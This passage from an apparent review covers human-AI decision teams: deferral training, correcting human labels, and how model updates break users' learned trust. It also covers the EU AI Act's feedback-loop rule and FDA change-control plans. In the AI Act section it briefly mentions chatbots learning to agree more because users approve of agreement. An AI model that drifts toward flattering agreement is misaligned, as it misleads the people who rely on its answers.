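Here *c* is the cost of consulting a person, and *q* is 1 if the system does so and 0 if it doesn't. During training, *q* can also take values in between. If the system is likely to send a case to a person, the model's own answer matters less, so training focuses more on the cases the model will have to handle alone.

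One test used the judgments of pathologists who had looked for breast cancer in lymph node images under time pressure. About 10% of the images accounted for 68% of their errors. On those images, a conventionally trained model was wrong 29% of the time, while the jointly trained one made no errors. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors on a group of images that people almost always judged correctly. The combined penalty for errors and consultations fell by 2%. There were only 127 images, so the difficult group contained about 13, and the improvement there came from about four.

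The method did better on galaxy photographs classified by volunteers. Joint training reduced the combined loss by 39% on average with the simplest models, but by only about 9% with somewhat larger ones. On the lymph-node images, the average benefit almost disappeared with the largest models. Wilder and colleagues explain that a limited model has to get some cases wrong, so it matters which ones, while a more capable model faces less of a trade-off. The benefit for today's much larger models is therefore uncertain, although a strong language model still shared many errors with people on the questions about overseeing AI.

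This kind of training also makes the system more dependent on people. The model's mistakes on easy cases are acceptable only if people continue to handle those cases well. If doctors start to accept its answers on those cases, or get out of practice, the team may do worse than it would with a conventional model. Developers would also need up-to-date examples of the mistakes people make without help. Wilder and colleagues used a fixed set of human answers, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last through repeated updates.

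Because people make different mistakes, *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups people with similar error patterns and trains a separate model for each group. One group might often mistake horses for deer. A new user labels a small set of items with known answers, and the system uses those labels to choose the matching model. That model then takes each new item and the user's label as input, and either keeps or changes the label.

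Pitawela and colleagues report that this method was more accurate than individual users and earlier methods on image and news-classification tasks. They count the wrong labels the model corrects separately from the right ones it changes to wrong. The initial test for everyday photographs had 200 items, which is a lot to ask of a busy specialist. The system chooses a model only once, so users would have to repeat the test if their errors changed, but repeating it would also show whether their unaided judgement was changing.

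*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a model of the person. The person proposes a set of possible answers, the AI responds with its own set, and they can discuss the case over several rounds. The user sets one limit on how often the AI may drop a correct answer that the person had proposed, and another on how often it may fail to supply one that the person had missed. As the correct answers become known, the system adjusts how readily it includes answers in its set. In tests with simulated medical conversations and with real people solving picture puzzles, it kept both kinds of failure close to the chosen limits.

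These limits apply to the share of all cases, so they can be easier to meet than they sound. If a doctor misses the right answer in 10% of cases and the second limit is also 10%, an AI that never supplies the answers the doctor misses still meets it. The user would need to set the limit well below the doctor's error rate. Noorani and colleagues' method also requires the true answer after every case, which the firm in the knapsack theory never had. It controls what the AI shows people but doesn't control their final decisions.

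### Updates that make trust unreliable

People who work with a model for a while learn when to rely on it. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if the new model is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with a recommendation from an AI each time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead pay for a guaranteed correct answer, which left them with no gain or loss.

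Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted all its answers earned nothing on average. But its errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, and workers could earn money by learning it. Halfway through, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to learn the pattern again.

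In an extreme case, an update could eliminate almost all of a worker's earnings. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly when the original Marvin errs earns $3.20. Suppose the new version makes 15 errors, all on objects for which the worker has learned to trust it. If the worker doesn't change strategy, they earn $2.60 from the correct recommendations they accept and lose $2.40 on the wrong ones, for a total of 20 cents.

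Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They used 5,000 examples instead of 200 to retrain a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but it kept only 40% of the old model's correct answers. Developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty for errors on items that the old model got right. In their tests, a moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, but a strong one reduced it more.

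However, perfect compatibility doesn't keep the human check independent. Suppose the model in the opening example goes from 20 errors to 15 without making any new ones. If the update corrects five errors that the doctor would have caught, 12 of the remaining 15 are shared and the catch rate falls from 40% to 20%. If it corrects five of the shared errors, the catch rate rises to 53%. Both updates have a perfect compatibility score, so developers need the doctor's unaided answers to tell them apart.

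Many hospitals use models to rank patients rather than to give yes-or-no answers. For these, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, look at pairs of patients in which only one had the bad outcome. They measure how many of the pairs that the old model ranked correctly are still in the right order after the update. The two models' AUCs set a minimum for this share:

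minimum compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

If an update raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, the new model could preserve as few as about 81% of the pairs that the old model ordered correctly. Ötles and colleagues included compatibility with the old model in the training of an updated model that predicted hospital deaths. Their model preserved about two more of every 100 correctly ordered pairs than updates chosen in standard ways, without a significant loss of AUC.

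An update can also fail a particular group of patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* compared two ways of updating a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. One retrained it on the same kinds of data as before, and the other added laboratory results, which only some patients had. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

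| Update | All admitted patients flagged | Admitted patients without laboratory results flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old kinds of data | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Laboratory results added | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Laboratory results added, separate alert thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The version with laboratory results found more patients overall, but it largely stopped flagging those who hadn't been tested yet. It had learned, correctly, that untested patients are less likely on average to need admission. A nurse who relied on the list for new arrivals would have no way of knowing that it had become much less useful for them. Training for compatibility only partly solved the problem, raising the figure for untested patients to 11.3%.

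Separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results worked much better, and a second hospital's data showed a similar pattern. But the separate thresholds didn't restore the old rate for every group. Among untested Black patients who needed admission, the model flagged 11.7% with separate thresholds, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. The researchers simulated all the updates on past records, so they didn't observe how staff would respond.

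Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses "update opacity" to mean that users can't tell how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor might see two patients with identical symptoms, one before an update and one after, and get a different diagnosis from the system for each. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily the right one. If hospitals update their copies of the system separately, a doctor who works at two of them could also get different answers on the same day.

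Explaining what changed and reporting regularly on each version could help, but Hatherley argues that all the available remedies have serious limits. Frequent updates make the problem harder. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had 75 objects to learn the new pattern from, while a coding agent that changes every five hours may change again before its users have learned anything. Less frequent releases would give people more time but leave known errors uncorrected for longer.

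### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

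This obligation doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable, and National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

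The rules for medical devices could still change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission may limit how the Act applies where a sector's own law already has similar requirements. General chatbots and coding assistants usually don't count as high-risk, so Article 15(4) wouldn't normally cover loops in which users approve of a chatbot's agreement and the chatbot learns to agree more.

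Article 15(4) applies to a false alarm that a doctor accepts and that later trains the next model. It is less clear whether it covers a doctor whose judgement moves towards the model's, at least until that doctor's decisions become training data. The article also doesn't prescribe a way to measure feedback loops, and a developer could comply without testing how well people perform without the model.

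The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the FDA required companies to leave an algorithm unchanged after approval. In 2019, the agency had proposed letting companies submit a plan for later changes, including how they would develop and test each one. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorises such a plan, called a predetermined change control plan, the company can make the changes covered by the plan without a new application.

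FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for updating a model describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. How much protection a plan gives depends on what the company agrees to test. A plan that required only that accuracy not fall would allow the updates in the opening example, after which the doctor could catch 2 of the model's 15 errors. A company could instead commit to withholding any update that lowers the share of the model's errors that doctors catch when working without it.
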